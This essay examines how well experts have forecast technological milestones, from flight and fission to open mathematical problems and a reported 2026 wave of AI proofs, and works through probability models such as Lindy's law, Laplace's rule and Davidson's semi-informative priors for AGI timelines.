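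Such forecasts were unstable, as surveys of AI researchers show. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022. The median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, fell from 2051 to 2027. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that a model had scored 118 of 120 points on the previous year's Putnam, where the best human had scored 90. The date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal fell from 2066 to 2037, and AI was doing that by 2026.

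### When one missing piece hides the goal

An airplane needs lift, control and thrust at the same time, and a machine that lacks one of them does not fly. The final result can therefore stay at zero while the number of missing parts falls from ten to one, as with the ten-step puzzles that a single mistake ruins. The Wrights' wind tunnel results mattered more than any glide they had made, but only people who knew the lift formula could have seen why.

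A lack of visible progress does not show whether a goal is near or far, because a field that needs one obtainable fact looks much like a field that needs a false claim to be true. In 1934 Szilard thought he might be one measurement away from a chain reaction in beryllium, but that prospect disappeared when physicists corrected the mass of helium. Machine translation also lacked one main ingredient in 1960, knowledge of the world, and supplying it took half a century.

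When a forecast depends on a single unknown fact, one date is a poor summary of what the forecaster knows. In February 1939 Fermi could reasonably have thought that a reactor would take a few years if uranium released enough neutrons, and might never work if it did not. "Fifty years" would have been a bad forecast in both cases. A more useful forecast would have given the odds of each case and named the experiment that would decide between them, which took an afternoon.

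The AI cases fit this account less well. Go programs had been improving for decades, and models scored above zero on MATH from the start, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The missing ideas sped up progress that had been slow. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that AlphaGo added only a little innovation to existing technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Someone could have listed most of its ingredients in 2014, but a chart of Go ratings would not have shown that they were nearly enough.

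### Forecasters who saw it coming

One objection is that these goals surprised only people who were badly informed or trusted their intuition. In aviation, Langley's forecast is the best support for this. In 1896 his unmanned, steam-powered model flew more than half a mile, and a year later he wrote that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He was right about the timing, but he expected to succeed with designs like his own, which failed twice in 1903. The Wrights knew by the end of 1902 that they were close, and they began building an engine. Most other people learned much later. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Scientific American did not declare until May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" that the brothers could fly.

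The history of nuclear energy gives the reply less support. Szilard foresaw what a chain reaction would mean and worked out its laws, but he had no way to tell when anyone would find the right element, as his letter of December 1938 shows. After March 1939, a small group of physicists could closely track progress toward the goal. Wartime secrecy kept their measurements from everyone else, so an outsider in 1942 saw less evidence of progress than the field had produced.

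The reply is strongest for Go. A year before AlphaGo's match with Lee, Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Experts at another meeting had agreed that a company such as Google could speed up progress if it tried. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. So Coulom's estimate of ten years was one opinion among several. But Yamashita was partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and his prediction was nearly right because an unusually large project made up for the slowdown. Brundage thinks that anyone who repeated the calculation shortly before AlphaGo would probably have changed the date.

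In mathematics the forecasters were well informed, and Steinhardt's panel even expected progress to accelerate, but their forecasts for the MATH benchmark were still far too low. AI nearly reached the Olympiad goal in 2024, a year before it succeeded, but the forecasters of 2021 did not have that warning.

Surveys that ask about many goals at once are a better guide to how often experts are too pessimistic. Of the milestones in the 2016 survey that Alexander could score in 2023, six came later than the median forecast and six came earlier. For the 2022 survey he counts nine that came early and none that came late, but none could have been late yet, because every median date was 2024 or later. It is fairer to count the milestones that came so early that researchers had given them less than a 10 percent chance of being reached by then. Eight of the 32 did, when about three would be normal.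 AI had already reached some of the eight before the survey began, but the researchers still placed them years in the future.

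## Open problems in mathematics as a test

People still repeat Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years and Léon Dostert's of five because both were wrong, so such stories are a poor sample of forecasts. Suppose experts forecast the dates of a hundred goals, and eighty arrive roughly on time, ten much earlier than forecast and ten much later. A writer could fill a book with the early arrivals and conclude that experts don't see advances coming, or with the late ones and conclude that experts fall for hype. Every story in either book could be true, even though the experts were right four times out of five. This is selection bias, and it weakens any general lesson from flight, fission or fusion.

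A historian who looks only at achieved goals will also think that goals are closer than they are. Flight and fission have dates of success to compare with the forecasts, but fusion power has none yet, and an abandoned goal never will. Suppose mathematicians have a 1 percent chance each year of solving any given problem in a large collection, so that the average wait is 100 years. After fifty years they will have solved about 39 percent of the problems, and the average wait for those alone will be about 23 years instead of 100.

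Open problems in mathematics avoid much of this bias. A conjecture is an exact statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so people cannot quietly change the goal later, and any resolution can be dated. Mathematicians also list problems before anyone knows which will be solved. David Hilbert published 23 in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems in 2000. For a newer list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems in pairs and judged which mattered more. The site fixes the ranks in each edition and keeps solved problems on record, so a forecaster in 2030 can score the whole list, not just the solved problems.

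Lists of open problems are also biased. Hilbert wanted problems that were difficult but not completely inaccessible, which excludes problems that looked hopeless. Mathematics is also one of the fields that favor AI because their results are easy to grade. A computer can check any proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

### Hilbert's three problems

In a lecture at Göttingen around 1920, Hilbert reportedly named three problems that are easy to state and very hard to solve, and guessed how long each would remain unsolved.

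The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros whose position was in doubt lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. Fermat's Last Theorem, from about 1637, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The last problem was to prove that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

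| Problem | Hilbert's reported expectation | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | He hoped to see a proof himself | 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The youngest listeners might see a proof | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Nobody in the hall would see a proof | 1930 |

Hilbert had the order of the problems backwards. He lived until 1943, long enough to see the proof he thought nobody in the room would see. An 18-year-old in the audience would have been 92 when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody there lived to see the Riemann hypothesis proved.

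The story comes from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert and depends on what Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture as a student and became a leading number theorist, remembered decades later. Mathematicians often repeat shorter versions that leave out the lecture. *Some transcendence results from a harmless irrationality theorem* (2013) reports that Hilbert expected the transcendence problem to be harder than the Riemann hypothesis, while *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem* (2026) reports that he doubted it would be solved before the other two. Hilbert's printed lecture of 1900 describes the transcendence proof as very difficult but does not rank the three problems. Although the dates of the solutions are certain, we do not know exactly how Hilbert worded his forecast.

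According to Siegel, Hilbert was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because there had been so much recent progress on it. One measure of progress is the number of zeros confirmed to be on the center line. *Climbing the Critical Line*, a chapter of John Derbyshire's history of the hypothesis, lists the totals: 15 by 1903, 25,000 by 1956, 81 million by 1979 and 100 billion by 2002. The count doubled about every three years for a century. But the zeta function has infinitely many zeros, so no count could prove the hypothesis, although a single zero off the line would refute it. Alan Turing, who thought the hypothesis was false, began to build a machine in the 1930s to look for one.

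The anecdote survives partly through selection, since few people would retell it if the three problems had been solved in the order Hilbert expected. Three problems can be solved in six different orders, so a random guess would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. The story does not show that experts' rankings are worthless, but it does give an example of a great mathematician who saw plenty of progress on one problem and none on another that was solved ten years later.

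### How long conjectures stayed open before 2026

The time taken to solve a conjecture varies widely. A table in Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, gives 8 years for the Adams conjecture, 24 for the Weil conjectures, 60 for the Burnside conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture. The average is about 43 years, but it has the bias described above because mathematicians have solved all four. A 2010 New Scientist article by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland had the same flaw. It used the times for 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous question about the limits of computers, by 2024.

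Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct this by including open problems. They took Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found usable dates for 144, of which mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012. They also allowed for the supply of conjectures growing by about 2 percent a year. Recent conjectures cannot yet have taken a century to resolve, so this growth makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. Hisano and Sornette then generated artificial lists of conjectures from four kinds of curve and compared them with the real list. All four fitted about equally well, and they preferred the simplest, an exponential in which each open conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being resolved each year. Under that model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of conjectures are resolved within about 69 years.

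Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* is a similar study for AI Impacts, also using conjectures from Wikipedia, which the group collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, the method takes the conjectures that were still open at that age and calculates the share resolved in the following year. If 50 conjectures reach the age of 30 and one is resolved within a year, the estimated share still open drops by a fiftieth. Problems that are open today count only up to their present age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely.

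| Years after the conjecture | Still open, half-life 69 years | Still open, half-life 117 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% |
| 200 | 13% | 31% |

Neither curve is reliable in detail. Wikipedia lists famous conjectures, and a conjecture often becomes famous by staying unsolved for a long time, so problems that took only a few years or decades to solve are probably missing. Bergal also suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it. Hisano and Sornette concluded that there were too few data, and that conditions changed too much, to determine the true distribution.

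An update to the New Scientist forecast put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent. At 1 percent a year, that is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within the 53 years to 2024. But by 2012 P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only about an 11 percent chance of a solution in the remaining 12. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, as the lower figure would lead one to expect.

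### The wave of AI proofs

Open problems began to be solved faster in the summer of 2026. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more advances by a model named Astra, and many mathematicians spoke of a phase transition (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some months earlier, Live Science had described AI as "still some distance" from solving a Millennium problem about equations, apparently the same one. OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved on November 20.

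To measure the change, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the hundred most mentioned, 32 were solved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The table shows how many solutions three different rates would have predicted for those six months, and how long the remaining 68 problems would take at each rate.

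| Rate taken from | Problems per year | Expected in six months | Years for the remaining 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1992–2025 | under 1 | under 0.5 | over 70 |
| Best year before 2026 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Latest six months | 64 | 32 | about 1 |

A forecaster using the long-term average would have expected at most one problem to be solved, and 32 to take about 35 years. The average was still a reasonable estimate. If about a hundred such problems were open at any time, it equals a little under 1 percent of them a year, close to Hisano and Sornette's 1 percent and the 0.6 percent implied by Bergal's half-life. The forecast failed because the average was based on mathematics done by people, and in 2026 machines took over much of the work.

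When the 2025 Olympiad results came out, nobody had measured how far contest problems are from research problems, though someone who followed AI instead of mathematics might have expected a change.

djbinder's ranking has limits. The number of papers that mention a problem measures attention, which is different from difficulty, and it favors problems with a well-known name. The analysis also appeared after the wave had begun, unlike Hilbert's list. Still, a mechanical rule leaves much less room for picking convenient cases than a writer's memory does. The count also answers one objection, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

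OpenAI's October release included results on 372 major open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 such problems, so it had results on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of the total. The model spent an average of only three hours on each result, so more computing might solve others. But a reader who saw only the 372 results would not know about the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model had nothing to report.

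### The last weeks before the Riemann proof

One of the October results, on the Riemann hypothesis itself, proved that no zeros lie in the outermost eighth of the strip on either side. Before that, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. They had now cleared a quarter of the strip, 167 years after Riemann stated the hypothesis. By Hanson's formula, the rest would have taken another 500 years, but the proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days later.

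Experts had not foreseen the partial result either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, described it as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". His remark could have supported either forecast. If any method strong enough for the partial result should also give the full one, a complete proof might be close. But the October paper had reached the partial result without the full one, so that assumption was already in doubt.

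Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted every step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 68 years to write at ten pages a day. Unless a much shorter proof exists, people working without AI may have been as far from the goal as the pessimists among them believed, even though the remaining distance was short for a machine.

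Extending the new rate would be as risky as extending the old one was. At 64 problems a year, the rest of djbinder's hundred would be solved by the end of 2027. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, since AI will have solved the easier ones first, though the models are also improving. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that AI is also using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few of these would teach mathematicians anything. If he is right, the number of important problems solved each year will eventually fall even if AI keeps getting better at solving them, and the count will stop being a useful measure of progress.

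### P versus NP

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, was still open in early December 2026. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed timetable is easy to check for clashes, but finding one without clashes may take an enormous search. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

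On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant quick to calculate. The permanent has no minus signs, and the best known methods for calculating it take roughly twice as much work with each added row. The new proofs establish that no method that only adds and multiplies can calculate the permanent quickly. This does not settle P versus NP, because a computer can also do other things, such as inspect single digits and choose its next step accordingly.

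Two leading complexity theorists drew opposite conclusions that autumn. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on November 25 that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the field's most important result of the year, "for now", but in December he repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

Aaronson was reacting to a run of results. AI had solved two central problems of the field, proving the Unique Games Conjecture in October and VP ≠ VNP seven weeks later. The run mainly shows how fast AI is moving, not how far P versus NP lies beyond VP ≠ VNP. Still, if several problems that experts considered very hard are solved within two months, the next may be solved soon too, and the earlier results may help. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) had argued that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's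 372 papers could use them to do "all sorts of new things".

Fortnow's reason is that he sees no good approach. Theorists have given him some support by proving that several broad families of methods cannot settle the question, but their proofs do not show how long the remaining methods would take. The lack of a visible approach is also weaker evidence that a solution is far off than it was a year ago, because OpenAI has since published a way to clear part of Riemann's strip of zeros, a problem for which mathematicians had seen no approach.

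Past rates do not show which of the two men is right. At the pre-2026 rate of 1 percent a year, P versus NP would have about a 10 percent chance of being solved within ten years. If it were a typical problem on djbinder's list of a hundred and the recent pace continued, it would have about a 54 percent chance of being solved within one year. It is probably not typical, because it is among the most famous problems in the field and has stayed unsolved through the recent period in which a third of the list was solved.

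Aaronson named no date, so only Fortnow's prediction could clearly turn out to be wrong. Evidence could still favor one of them before anyone finds a proof. If someone finds an approach that avoids the known barriers and that other theorists consider promising, Fortnow's main reason for doubt will be gone. If AI solves most of the other famous problems over the next few years but makes no progress on this one, Aaronson's run of results will look like a poor guide to it.

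## Probability models for an unknown distance

A fixed chance of success each year, such as the 1 percent that fitted the record of mathematical conjectures, works like a die that someone rolls once a year until a 1 comes up. With a 20-sided die, each roll succeeds with probability p = 1/20. The expected wait, E, is one roll plus, if that roll fails, the same wait over again:

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, so E = 1/p = 20

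This calculation does not depend on how many rolls have already failed, so the expected wait stays at twenty rolls. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless.

The calculation requires knowing how many sides the die has, and nobody knows the equivalent number for AGI. When the number of sides is uncertain, failed rolls are evidence about it. Suppose a hidden coin toss has decided whether the die has 20 sides or 1,000.

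| Failed rolls | Chance that the die has 20 sides | Chance that the next roll succeeds | Expected further rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% | 510 |
| 20 | 27% | 1.4% | 738 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.13% | 994 |

Each failure makes it more likely that the die is the larger one, so the expected wait grows even though the die never changes. Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to a range of possible difficulties instead of two. The result depends on how they spread the probability over that range.

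### Equal chances for each doubling

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine. He defines a problem's difficulty D as the total effort needed to solve it, and assumes that people do not know D even to within a factor of ten. For example, they might think that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs usually form a wide, smooth curve, so any short stretch of it is nearly flat. A flat curve on this scale, called a log-uniform prior, gives every doubling of difficulty the same probability.

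Complete ignorance of scale leads to the same distribution. If someone has no idea how big a problem is, measuring it in researcher-months instead of researcher-years should not change their beliefs. The range from 10 to 20 must then be as probable as the range from 20 to 40 or from 5,000 to 10,000, because changing the unit can turn any of these ranges into another.

This cannot be true at every scale. There are infinitely many doublings above any starting point and infinitely many halvings below it, and if all had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. A forecaster therefore has to choose a smallest plausible difficulty, x, and a largest, y. For any effort z between them,

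P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the field reaches z without success, the forecaster drops the part of the range already covered and scales up the rest:

P(success in the next doubling) = log 2 / log(y/z)

The table assumes a difficulty between 1,000 and 1,024,000 researcher-years, a range of ten doublings.

| Researcher-years without success | Doublings left | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
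|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 32,000 | 5 | 20% |
| 256,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 512,000 | 1 | 100% |

The chance rises after each failure because the upper limit is fixed. If the limit were about a thousand times higher, the chance at 32,000 researcher-years would be 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 5. If a field reached 512,000 researcher-years without success, researchers would have good reason to doubt the limit rather than expect certain success.

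How long a doubling takes depends on how fast effort grows. If a field has had the same number of researchers for fifty years, doubling their total work takes another fifty. If the total doubles every five years, the field gets a doubling in a tenth of that time, and each doubling has its own chance of success. Rapid growth in compute is therefore a reason to expect AGI sooner, even for someone who has no idea how much compute AGI needs.

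Cotton-Barratt lists situations that the flat distribution does not fit. If part of the work is long but predictable, D must be at least as large as that part. If a slow method would certainly work, D cannot be larger than the effort that method takes. People can also tell that some problems are not about to be solved. For example, nobody expects the next $100 of fusion research to solve the problem.

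A problem may also have no solution. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the task is possible, as he agreed when a reader asked how long to practice a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it works. A forecaster can also assign a probability to there being no solution. Someone who starts with a 50 percent chance that a solution exists, and then sees half of the doublings fail, should lower that chance to a third.

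### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan should be expected to last about as long again as it already has, needs no upper limit. It follows from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a long lifespan falls in proportion to its length. If m is the shortest possible lifespan, then for any T above m

P(lifespan longer than T) = m/T

Something that has already lasted t years lasts at least s more with probability

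P(lasts s more | lasted t) = [m/(t + s)] / [m/t] = t/(t + s)

The minimum m cancels out, so only the present age matters. The probability is one half when s equals t, so the median remaining life equals the age so far.

| Age so far | 25% chance of ending within | 50% within | 75% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2.3 years | 7 years | 21 years | 63 years |
| 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
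| 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this pattern can arise even if the thing in question never becomes more durable. Suppose it has a constant chance k of ending per year, and an observer considers every value of k from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. For a known k, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the values gives

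P(survives t years) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt) when Kt is large

This has the same form as m/T. As with the die, survival is evidence that k is small, so the observer expects a longer future even though nothing about the object has changed.

Scott Alexander applied the law to AI on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He dated the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, and gave a 22 percent chance that it would end within another two years. This matches the formula, which gives 1 − 7/9 = 2/9.

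Alexander also writes that a process will "on average" last as long again, but this formula fixes the median, and the mean it implies is infinite. Ord points out that the mean and the median cannot both equal the present age. Making the mean equal the present age requires squaring the probability, to (t/(t + s))². The chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent, nearly double the 22 percent from the original formula.

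### How soon a new paradigm might come

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if, as some skeptics claim, large language models cannot become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. By Lindy's law, the next advance of that size has a 3/(9 + 3) = 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. If AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years.

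Alexander answers the objection that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. He replies that growing fields also gain researchers, which has usually kept the time between advances about constant, and that AI is gaining them unusually fast. He also considers how long it takes to get the most out of a new method. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and a new method could use the computers they have already built.

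The argument shows that AGI could need a new paradigm without being far away. It does not show that AGI is near, because the same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years. Alexander also assumes that one such advance would be enough. A skeptic who thinks AGI needs three such advances in sequence can accept his arithmetic and still expect a long wait.

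### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived two centuries ago, does for separate trials roughly what Lindy's law does for continuous time. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes,

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial as the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is almost the same as Lindy's t/(t + s). *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also applies the rule to trends. A seven-year trend would have a 1 in 9 chance of breaking in the next year and a 20 percent chance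 of breaking within two.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried the rule on AGI. The field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and he counted each calendar year since then as one trial. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so under the rule the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 1 − 65/81, or about 20 percent.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The chance of success within ten years also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

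*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the rule's dependence on the unit of time. If an event has not happened in n years, the revised rule gives a chance of m/(n + m) that it happens in the next m years, which is Lindy's law again. But the rule still gives a field that has worked for one year without success a 50 percent chance of succeeding in the next year.

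### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and replaced its arbitrary starting assumptions with four inputs:

- The start date is the year from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year or a 1 percent increase in compute.
- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimate.

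After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. A larger v represents more confidence in the initial estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

To choose N, he compared AGI with several reference classes, or groups of past and possible achievements. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He found eleven successful examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Because this list left out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of work, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He derived a probability of about 1/170 from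 famous mathematical conjectures, but considered them the least informative class. His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

Here is the full calculation with calendar years as trials, a start in 1956, N = 300 and v = 1. The 64 failures up to 2020 lower the chance for 2021 to 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

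363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Nearly everything cancels. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

In this calculation, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, so a very low forecast must come mainly from thinking that AGI looked extremely hard in 1956. The failures are much stronger evidence against Laplace's rule, which gave a 1 in 65 chance of going 64 years without AGI, than against Davidson's central inputs, which gave an 82 percent chance.

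He then counted each 1 percent increase in total research work as a trial, which raised the central estimate for 2036 to 8 percent. Counting each 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest AI system instead raised it to 15 percent. A doubling of compute contains about 70 such increases, whether it takes six months or ten years, so faster growth means more trials per year. Finally, he combined the three versions and included some chance that AGI is impossible.

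| Inputs | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

### Davidson's forecast in 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will include 70 failures, and its estimated chance of AGI by 2036 will have fallen from 4.2 percent to 10/379, or 2.6 percent. In the same period, AI went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The estimate falls because the formula takes into account only that nobody has built AGI yet.

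Forecasters who use other evidence now give much higher figures. The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave about a 20 percent chance that AGI, under a demanding definition, will exist before 2039. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then Davidson's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used all the evidence he knew of to put the chance of AI that transforms the world at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. His 2036 figure could be close to Davidson's 8 percent, but his 2100 figure was already more than three times Davidson's 20 percent, although the two forecasts define their goals differently.

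Davidson presented his estimate as a starting point for people to revise in light of other evidence, so none of this refutes it. Raising the probability from 2.6 percent to 50 percent takes evidence that is 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Rising test scores alone are not such evidence if they would have risen just as fast with AGI further away. A forecaster who makes such a large revision needs some further reason to think that today's abilities are close to what AGI requires.

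### Choosing what to count

The obvious objection to these models is that their answer can change with the start date. Davidson tested this for calendar-year trials by replacing 1956 with other dates, including 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. He also considered 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work.

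| Start date | AGI by 2036 if N = 50 | AGI by 2036 if N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 12% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% |

The start date matters less when N is large, because failures then change the estimate less. The figures for 5000 BC also give a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth instead, the estimate for N = 300 rose from 0.22 to 2.7 percent. The choice among reasonable start dates therefore affects his answer much less than the choice of N does.

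Lindy's law takes age as its only input, so it can give hopeful or discouraging figures for the same field, depending on whether the forecaster counts from the last paradigm or from the beginning of AI research. Alexander says the age should be the time since the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, so in May 2026 the trend was arguably two years old instead of seven, and its chance of changing again within two years was 50 percent instead of 22 percent. That change could be another acceleration. If the law is applied to AGI itself, 70 years without AGI imply a median wait of 70 more, until 2096, and a 12.5 percent chance of success within ten years.

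The choice of unit is harder to settle. Davidson can cancel out trivial changes, such as counting months instead of years, by adjusting the first-trial probability to match. But choosing between years and compute requires a judgment about what drives progress, and his central estimates range from 4 to 15 percent depending on that choice. The reference classes leave even more room for judgment. He thought reasonable people could differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction, and Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) names these classes as one of the most important parts of the method. His range of 1 to 18 percent conveys this uncertainty better than a single figure such as 8 percent, and it still rules out near-certainty that AGI will or won't come by 2036, at least as a starting point.

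### Whether a trend has a lifespan

It is doubtful that a law about lifespans applies to trends in AI scores at all, because these trends have no clear start or end. A book goes out of print on a particular day, but a trend can bend slightly, pause or speed up, and its start depends on where someone begins the graph. A forecaster can reduce the problem by defining the end in advance, for example as the first year in which time horizons fail to double, but that does not make a trend's age a good guide to its future.

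The physicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula as Lindy's law by assuming that we see things at a random moment of their existence. Half of those moments fall in the first half of a thing's existence, so he gave anything he observed an even chance of lasting at least as long again. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, replies that this is true only for someone who does not know the thing's age, and that someone who does should also use whatever else they know about how long such things last.

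In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. By Gott's formula these were excellent bets, but Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. The formula can make other events look too distant as well. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 years without winning baseball's World Series, so by the formula they had an even chance of waiting at least 99 more. They won in 2016. If each of the thirty teams had an equal chance every year, the probability of waiting at least 99 more years would be 3.5 percent.

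Caves concludes that the formula is reasonable only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Ord's mathematics supports a similar limit. Lindy's law can hold even when the risk of ending rises as a power of age, but it breaks down when the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old people. A trend that depends on exponentially growing spending may be closer to the exponential case. Suppose a trend has lasted seven years, uses 1 percent of the world's output, and needs 2.5 times as much money each year as the year before. It would need the world's entire output in about five years, but Lindy's law would still give it a 58 percent chance of lasting at least five more years.

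Alexander accepts the general point and reserves Lindy's law for trends whose causes nobody can model. Analysts can model the causes of AI progress only in part, because they can estimate how many data centers companies will build but not how many new ideas researchers will find.

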